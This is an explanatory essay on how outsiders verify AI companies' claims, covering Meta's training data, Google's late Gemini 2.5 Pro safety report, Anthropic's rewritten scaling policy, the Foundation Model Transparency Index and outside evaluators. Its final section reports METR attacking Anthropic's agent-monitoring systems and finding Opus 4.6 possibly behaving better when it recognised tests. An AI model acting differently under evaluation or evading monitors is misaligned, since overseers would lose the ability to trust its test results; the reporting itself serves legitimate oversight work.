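Claims about training data are among the hardest for outsiders to check, and lawsuits have been the main way to test them. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it wrote that the training data was "all collected from publicly available sources". Writers including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman had already sued the company for copyright infringement. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused to let Meta black out large parts of the filings. He wrote that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets from competitors.

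According to an internal Meta document among the unsealed papers, the AI team got approval to use LibGen, an online library of pirated books, after employees took the question to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. Employees also warned that press coverage of Meta's use of a dataset it knew was pirated could weaken its position with regulators.

Meta's public statement was more misleading than false. Anyone can download books from LibGen, so the books were "publicly available" in a literal sense. But most readers would take the phrase to mean text that its owners had put online, and Meta's employees evidently knew that the public would see a difference. Without the file, nobody outside Meta could have established that the statement was misleading. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta on its use of the books for training, but as in Musk's case, the legal result did not settle the matter. He blamed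 the authors' arguments for the outcome and did not declare the practice lawful in general.

### Selection, delay and settlement

Litigants choose which documents to release based on what will help them win. OpenAI's ellipsis is a small example of this, and its later blog posts contain larger ones. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* describes the company's aim as "pretty clear". A timeline that OpenAI published with those emails skips from March 2019, when it announced its for-profit arm, to March 2023, when Musk started xAI. It omits Microsoft's first investment and the exclusive licence that Musk had called the opposite of open. Musk's lawyers had the opposite incentive, so the two sides together probably released most of the documents that helped either one. Documents that embarrassed both sides, or had no bearing on the legal claims, could easily have stayed in the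 lawyers' files.

The documents also became public late. Sutskever's email came out after eight years, long after OpenAI had stopped publishing the details of its most advanced models. The white paper came out after nine months, in time for the last round of negotiations on the AI Act.

A settlement can stop a lawsuit from revealing anything more. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and so avoided a trial at which its employees would have had to testify. The terms of a settlement can be kept secret even from another party to the case. In September 2026 a judge refused to let OpenAI see the terms on which Apple had settled with Musk's company in a lawsuit against both Apple and OpenAI, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

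Most AI companies have never faced an opponent with Musk's money and personal knowledge of the events. The public knows far more about what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other in 2016 than about the founding of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The reason may only be that nobody has sued those two companies over how they began.

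## Google's late model report and Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Reporters found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. They needed only the wording of a few pledges and some dates, not a lawsuit or a source inside the company. On 9 April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model had been out for two weeks, still without a safety report. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments. Whether it was keeping them depends largely on what counts as releasing a model.

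### Two pledges without a deadline

Google made the first pledge in July 2023, when it and six other companies agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety tests (including tests for dangerous capabilities, if they can be disclosed responsibly), the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

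The scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of both. Even if the frontier moves whenever a company releases something better, Google's launch post puts the model in scope, because Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it on one well-known programming test, by 70.3% to 63.8%, but after making that claim Google could hardly have argued that the model was out of scope.

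Google made the second pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, as one of 16 companies that accepted the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to be open about how they did this, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

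Neither text sets a deadline for a report. Google never explicitly promised to publish a report at about the same time as the public release it covers, though most readers would expect it to.

### Twelve weeks of Gemini 2.5 Pro

| Date in 2025 | Days after launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google offers the model to paying subscribers and in AI Studio, its site for developers |
| 29 March | 4 | Google opens it to all users of the Gemini app, free of charge |
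| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a model card without results on dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | 34 | Google publishes a longer card with those results |
| By 18 June | 85 | Google publishes a technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family |

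Tech Newsday's *Google Rolls Out Latest “Most Intelligent” AI To All Users* (2025) gives the date of the free rollout, and Harry Booth of TIME gives the dates of both cards.

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), listed the kinds of safety test the company had run but gave results only for a few automated ones, such as how often the model broke content rules. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and named no outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the document "meager". He wrote on X that either Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it had a new policy of holding back results until every user had access. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan (2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*) that any suggestion of a broken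 commitment was "inaccurate", and that a fuller report would come "once per model family".

### What counts as a release

Google's best defence came from Tulsee Doshi, the head of product. She told TechCrunch that an experimental rollout lets the company release a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She said Google had already run the safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch. But Google had already given this model to its hundreds of millions of free users, saying on X that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". Delaying the card would be sensible for a much smaller trial, such as one with a few thousand volunteers.

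The lawmakers disputed this definition in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organised by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The letter said that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". It asked Google to adopt that definition, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model. The letter was slightly unfair about the dates, because it said that a minimal card appeared "a month later" when it took 22 days, and it left out the longer card of 28 April.

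If 25 March counts as the release date, Google published the first model card three weeks after release and the results on dangerous capabilities nearly five weeks after. If the production launch in June counts as the release, Google published both early. If the release was the change of label from "Experimental" to "Preview", which came between those dates, the first card was either days late or on time.

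The lawmakers' definition is better. The White House text refers to "public releases", and the public had the model by the end of March. Google also undermined its own distinction in a footnote to a later version of the card, where it explained that the model it had called "Preview" was the experimental one of 25 March. The first card therefore described the model that people had already been using for three weeks, not an improved one.

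Even so, Google's pledge to publish a report had no deadline, so it is hard to say that Google broke its exact words. PauseAI seems to have noticed a similar problem with the promise to assess risks before deployment. Its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accused Google of breaking only "the spirit" of that promise.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. In April Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model. In the longer card Google mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them and while saying little about their involvement. It named some of them to TIME only on the day the lawmakers' letter came out, 157 days after the launch. They were the UK AI Security Institute and three private organisations, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

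Google also told TIME that the UK institute received the model only after 25 March. Yet the spokesperson told Nolan (2025), for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the institute's checks were part of Google's "development process". Both statements can be true if development continued until June, but a reader who thought the model came out in March would have assumed that the institute saw it before release.

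Other AI companies were slow too. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool. When the lawmakers wrote, xAI had not published one for Grok 4, which was released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, told TIME that the group chose Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Reading two copies of the same page

Google put the updated card at the same web address as the first, replacing the original. PauseAI's background paper links to copies of the card from 17 April and 2 May, saved by the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The copies differ, which shows that Google changed the card between those dates. TIME's date for the update, 28 April, falls between them.

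By 9 May, Google had added new results to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* and changed its description of the testing. In the original, Google wrote that it had run a range of safety tests "prior to release", and the tests it listed included those for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework. In the updated version, Google dropped the words "prior to release" and wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. When Google tested 2.5 itself, the model stayed below that level but set off an early warning for its ability to help with cyberattacks.

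These edits fit Bankston's suspicion that Google had not finished testing in March, but they don't prove it. Google gave no dates for the tests, and it may have dropped the phrase because the new card covered two versions of the model with different release dates. A reporter who noticed the edits could ask Google when it ran the cyberattack tests on Gemini 2.5.

Some numbers also changed between the cards. In the first card, Google reported that the model was 12.6% better than an older Gemini at following instructions while staying safe. In the May card, the figure for the same model was 4.3%. Google disclosed that it had improved its tests and that the new results were not comparable with earlier ones, so there is no sign of deceit. But a reader with only the May card would not know that the first figure was about three times as high.

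Change trackers automate this work by saving a page at intervals and flagging differences. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) records the time of capture, a link to the Wayback Machine and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the file. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so anyone can check that the saved copy hasn't changed since the tracker captured it. But the tracker first saved this card on 6 July 2026 and has no record of earlier edits.

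Some publishers log changes to their own pages. The log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the page first appeared on 21 May 2024 and that officials added more companies in February 2025. It also shows that Nolan and TIME were both wrong to date the summit to February 2024.

### The pause Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic makes such comparisons easier than Google does. Its website lists past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy with their dates, often with a "redline", a copy marked to show every deletion and insertion. The list has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the policy most. Anthropic may have thought a redline of such a thorough rewrite would be unreadable. Readers who want to see what version 3.0 removed have to compare it with the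 previous version themselves.

The largest deletion was Anthropic's commitment to pause. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to stop if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Firstpost, an Indian news site, quotes the commitment as one to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The commitment did not depend on what other companies were doing.

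In version 3.0 Anthropic argues against pausing alone. It wrote that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe", a passage quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy's table of contents reflects the change, with a new appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors" and the old safety levels reduced to an appendix of notes.

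Anthropic gave its reasons publicly. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

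Critics replied that a promise to stop is worth having only if the company keeps it when stopping hurts the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. He also asked why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

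Comparing the versions proves that Anthropic withdrew the promise, but proving that Anthropic broke it would require evidence that, before February 2026, the company trained or released a model that the old policy forbade. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy. The critics are right that this made the pause much weaker than it looked, because a company that can cancel its promise when rivals catch up has committed to pausing only when it has little to lose.

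Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. But the same text lets a company's approach "evolve" if it publishes its reasons, so a signatory could drop nearly any commitment by publishing an explanation. Anthropic published its reasons when it rewrote its policy.

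The new policy is easier to check in one respect, because Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months and outsiders can see whether one has appeared. They could rarely have told whether the old policy required a pause, since Anthropic judged both its models and its safeguards. They still can't see what Anthropic leaves out of a report, and the new policy includes a section on redactions.

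### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check a whole set of pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on words from the original text. The commitment on public reporting became seven questions, such as whether the company reports its safety evaluations, and the one on protecting model weights became three.

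They then looked for evidence on each of the 16 companies that had signed by 2024, making 480 decisions in all. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done the thing in question. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis, and stopped at the end of 2024.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 points out of 30. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google and Anthropic, scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

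A company can score zero without having broken its word. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the low scorers largely don't develop models, so the commitment fitted them badly. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, whereas OpenAI had signed 17 months before it. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do. The same is true of scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues modelled their method.

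A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, since a company may get points for work it would have done anyway. None of the 30 questions concerns timing, so if Wang and colleagues had extended their search to the end of April 2025, Google's updated card could have earned the same points as one published on launch day. Their main recommendation, which would help with this, is that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them and that companies report publicly on what they have done, for instance after six months.

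### From pledges to duties

California's SB 53 turned part of these pledges into law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a large developer must publish a risk framework and review it every year. It must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, with the results of its risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

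Unlike the pledges, the statute sets a deadline. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model, which means making it available for others to use. By that definition, Google's card would have been 22 days late. The law makes an exception for releases meant mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release, but this would be difficult for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

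California's SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. The law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the Seoul text has a similar provision. Anthropic also calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53.

The law's ban on false statements covers more than compliance with frameworks. DLA Piper (2025) explains that no frontier developer, whatever its size, may mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Before passing the ban, lawmakers added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on LessWrong, objects that the ban gives companies a reason to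 say less about catastrophic risk. Companies could say less in interviews and blog posts, but large developers must still publish the framework and the reports.

The European Union relies more on officials. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. A reporter may therefore learn more about a model from its Californian report, even though the European report sent to the AI Office is fuller.

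Like Google's case, an early accusation under SB 53 was a dispute over wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. Only the Attorney General can sue under the law, so the Midas Project could not ask a judge to decide which reading was right.

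## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring of the White House pledges on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on how much they publish about themselves. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released the third edition on 9 December 2025 and announced it in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

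A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, but the researchers do not test whether its statements are true.

### How a company gets its score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) took a team of researchers a year to produce. They looked for companies whose models are important because of their cost, abilities or effect on society, and tried to include different countries and kinds of model. In April 2025 they asked 23 companies to write a report about themselves. Seven agreed, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. The researchers scored another six anyway, including Anthropic and xAI, because they considered them too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and have no score.

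The researchers judge each company on one flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company gets as much credit for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out as for publishing what the model cost to build.

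The seven companies that agreed to take part had at least four weeks to answer all 100 questions, and they could use the report to publish facts for the first time. For the other six, the researchers searched the companies' own websites, papers and regulatory filings, and ignored what journalists had written. They also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 to run the same search. For the average company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 questions and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so people checked everything it found and decided all the scores.

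Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. They then sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond. Many companies sent long emails or asked for meetings, and some supplied new information. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after this stage, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. By comparison, six points separate Google and OpenAI in the final results.

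### One point for OpenAI, none for Anthropic

One indicator measures whether a company discloses its policy for keeping and deleting users' data. Someone who asks a company to delete a conversation already in its training data would want to know whether the company will also leave it out of the models it is training now or trains later. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic a zero because they found that it left this unclear. They gave OpenAI a one because they thought it had described its policy well enough.

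A company with no deletion policy would also have scored zero. The point OpenAI scored doesn't show that the company deletes the data. Outsiders could check that only with access to its systems.

The decision was closer on the first indicator, which covers how a company acquires its training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI said it used public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, but it scored zero. Anthropic scored one for a similar but more specific list, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic mentioned paid contractors, said it used data only from users who had opted in, and described its web crawler. A reader who saw only the two scores could easily think that OpenAI had said nothing about its data sources.

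### The 2025 results

| Company | Model | Score | Who wrote the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Researchers |
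| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Researchers |

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28 in one passage, but 46 and 31 elsewhere. Only the second pair produces their published average of 40.69, so the first is evidently a mistake.

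Companies disclosed least about their training data. The average company earned 15% of the points for disclosing the data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders can examine or reproduce it. It earned 26% on computing power and 25% on how people use the model. Ten of the 13 companies published none of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. Only IBM and Writer said what their models cost, which was about $10 million for IBM and $7 million to $8 million for Writer.

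Twelve of the 13 companies published test results, but no company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than its ability warrants, so readers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

OpenAI earned none of the nine points for computing power. One is for explaining how a company divides its computing power among the teams working on the model, which is close to what outsiders wanted to know about the Superalignment team. Google, whose safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, did not earn the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it.

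### Which groups did better

Wan and colleagues found that several groups of companies scored above average. IBM belongs to all of them, so the averages are worth recalculating without it.

| Group | Average | Without IBM | Companies outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses (4 companies) | 68.0 | 59.0 | 28.6 |
| Wrote its own report (7) | 54.1 | 47.3 | 25.0 |
| Lets people download the model's weights (5) | 50.0 | 38.8 | 34.9 |
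| Signed the EU's code of practice, at least in part (8) | 45.0 | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| Has its headquarters in the United States (9) | 43.0 | 36.5 | 35.5 |

The first two groups still have a large lead without IBM. The other three are ahead by only one to four points, which means little with so few companies. Whether a company publishes its model's weights is a particularly poor guide to how much else it publishes. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download their models but averaged about 30 points.

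Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling to businesses disclose more because their customers ask for it. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of its risks, so the bank wants to know about the training data and how the model was tested. This is plausible, though Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

Companies that wrote their own reports may have scored higher because they could reveal facts nobody else could have found, or because they were already more open. To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as its terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group was therefore more open anyway, but its lead was much larger on the whole index, where it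 scored more than twice as high, so much of the difference probably comes from writing the report. For this reason, Anthropic's 46 can't safely be compared directly with Google's 41, although Anthropic did comment on the report that the researchers had written.

### The large companies in the middle

The index covers five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI ranked fourth to seventh, and Meta ranked ninth, one point behind DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues propose that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from being very open. They also considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, but know of no evidence that it does.

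Their explanation fits most of the scores, but so does a simpler one. The five did worse than other companies on upstream indicators, which cover many of their trade secrets, and slightly better on downstream ones, where a company can earn points by publishing policies. Rich companies with similar secrets and large policy teams would get similar scores even if they did not care about the ranking. Their explanation also fits Meta poorly, because Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and a company trying hard to avoid a low rank could have done more to prevent that.

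### Three editions with different questions

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies on 100 indicators, using information the companies had already made public. The average score was 37, and the highest was Meta's 54. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 companies on the same indicators, and the average rose to 58. This time the companies wrote reports, in which they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of the improvement was therefore real, but it came from companies answering the researchers' questions rather than from a general change in what they told the public.

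Stanford HAI wrote in a headline that transparency was "on the decline" in 2025, because the average score had dropped by 17 points. Most of that drop came from a change in which companies were scored. The 2025 edition included DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and those four averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16.

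The indicators also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers produced the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. They deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. Under the old rules, a company could get a point for saying that its model could do "text generation", which is true of every chatbot. It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore have lost points.

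Facts that companies have stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had previously said that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), but it stopped disclosing the amount. Meta had said that it used 16,000 chips of a particular type. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.

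At the end of July 2026, the latest edition listed on the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was from December 2025. A journal published the paper on that edition in 2026, so a citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the December 2025 edition.

### What a point is worth

A company can earn some points without publishing the information an indicator covers. Developers had complained that they could not report facts only another firm knew, such as how much energy a rented data centre used. Wan and colleagues now give the point if the developer says it lacks the information and names the firm that has it. They generally also give the point if the developer makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure.

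This is fair to the developer, but it makes the score harder to interpret. Writer received all five points for usage data for answering the questions honestly, but the public still can't look up how many people use Palmyra X5. Wan and colleagues report that no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its model, and that Writer said it lacked such information from its customers.

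IBM, which scored 95, evidently prepared carefully for the assessment. The researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost every IBM answer has the same format as the example. But IBM also published things that no other company did, including the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. This makes its results more useful than numbers alone.

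The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and say they did not affect the scores. They also disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final. IBM's 23-point lead is too large for a few generous scoring decisions to explain, and anyone can read the published reports and disagree with them.

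One company that declined to take part said that this kind of disclosure was not appropriate for companies selling to other businesses. The results are good evidence against this, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

Google raised a more serious objection, that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods, especially when combined with other facts about a model. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said only that the information was proprietary. Wan and colleagues reply that such choices are largely up to each company, since IBM earned every upstream point. IBM's example shows that a company can publish these figures and stay in business. But rivals have less to learn from IBM's $10 million model than from one of Google's best, so Google might still lose something by publishing the same figures.

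The objection is weaker for the indicator on how companies protect their model weights. A detailed description could help a thief, but Wan and colleagues say the indicator requires little detail. Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information, earned the point. So did six other companies, some of which disclosed their measures because of the index.

Wan and colleagues also caution that, because they are all based in the United States and searched mainly in English, they may have missed disclosures elsewhere or asked questions that suit American companies. A Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which reduces the risk of missed disclosures but doesn't address the choice of questions.

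### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

A company can disclose something to the public and still keep it from the person it affects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one paragraph of the 319-page system card described a new restriction on requests for help with developing the most advanced AI models, such as designing chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user", in the original wording that Willison (2026) copied the next day.

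Fable 5 would still answer such a request, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse. Another copy of the paragraph, in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists methods including changing the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which alter the model's internal activity while it works. For risky questions about biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic instead passed the question to a less capable model and told the user.

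In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that the protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

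Anthropic had argued that the restriction would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. By 10 June it had given in. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, says that the company's apps now send these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to use the older model instead.

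Anthropic announced the policy on launch day in a 319-page document, but someone who had read all of it still could not have told whether the restriction had affected a particular answer. A researcher who got bad code from Fable 5 would not have known whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had taken her for a competitor. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Without a notice, users affected by such an error would not know to complain or try another model.

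The index has not scored Fable 5. One of its indicators covers whether a company discloses which behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits in its model, and Anthropic earned that point for Claude 4. The original paragraph about Fable 5 would have counted towards the same point, even though it stated that users would not be told. The index's scorers take no position on whether the 0.03% figure was accurate. Only someone with access to Anthropic's records could check it.

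Anthropic noted in the system card's change log that it had replaced the safeguards and rewritten the description. It kept a section on how the first version might have affected the model's welfare, where it wrote that the safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic did not mention in either place that it had planned not to tell users. Readers have to use a copy, such as Willison's, to find the sentence that caused the protest.

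## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can sometimes see the kind of internal records that could confirm or refute Anthropic's 0.03% figure. Companies have let some of them read test logs, question staff and try unreleased models. In March 2026 the non-profit METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees attacked systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR reported similar results in October from an exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. A newspaper would be unlikely to be invited to do such an exercise, since it could publish the weaknesses immediately.

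Evaluators get access partly by promising to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for what METR learns, from public information to material that only some of its staff may see. Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

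METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under nondisclosure agreements. In the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its staff wrote that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found, and asked people not to call the work an audit. Evaluators have more freedom now, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators still often had limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

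### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed that section using unpublished material from Anthropic. In its review, published on 8 May, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

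Much of the criticism concerned an internal survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, offered too few answer choices and framed its questions badly. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey than in a large one. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

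METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but that more evidence had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research and development in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it was doing so. A newspaper could therefore have accurately reported in a headline that METR had faulted Anthropic's argument, but not that METR thought the model was dangerous.

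Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which described the report as METR had first received it. Readers needed the Wayback Machine to find out what Google's first model card had contained, but they can still read about the miscounted answer in METR's original review after Anthropic corrects it.

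In March, METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on Anthropic's report about the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people gave it. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it thought the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

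In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because of public evidence. Private access seems to have been more useful for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's argument than for establishing that the model was safe.

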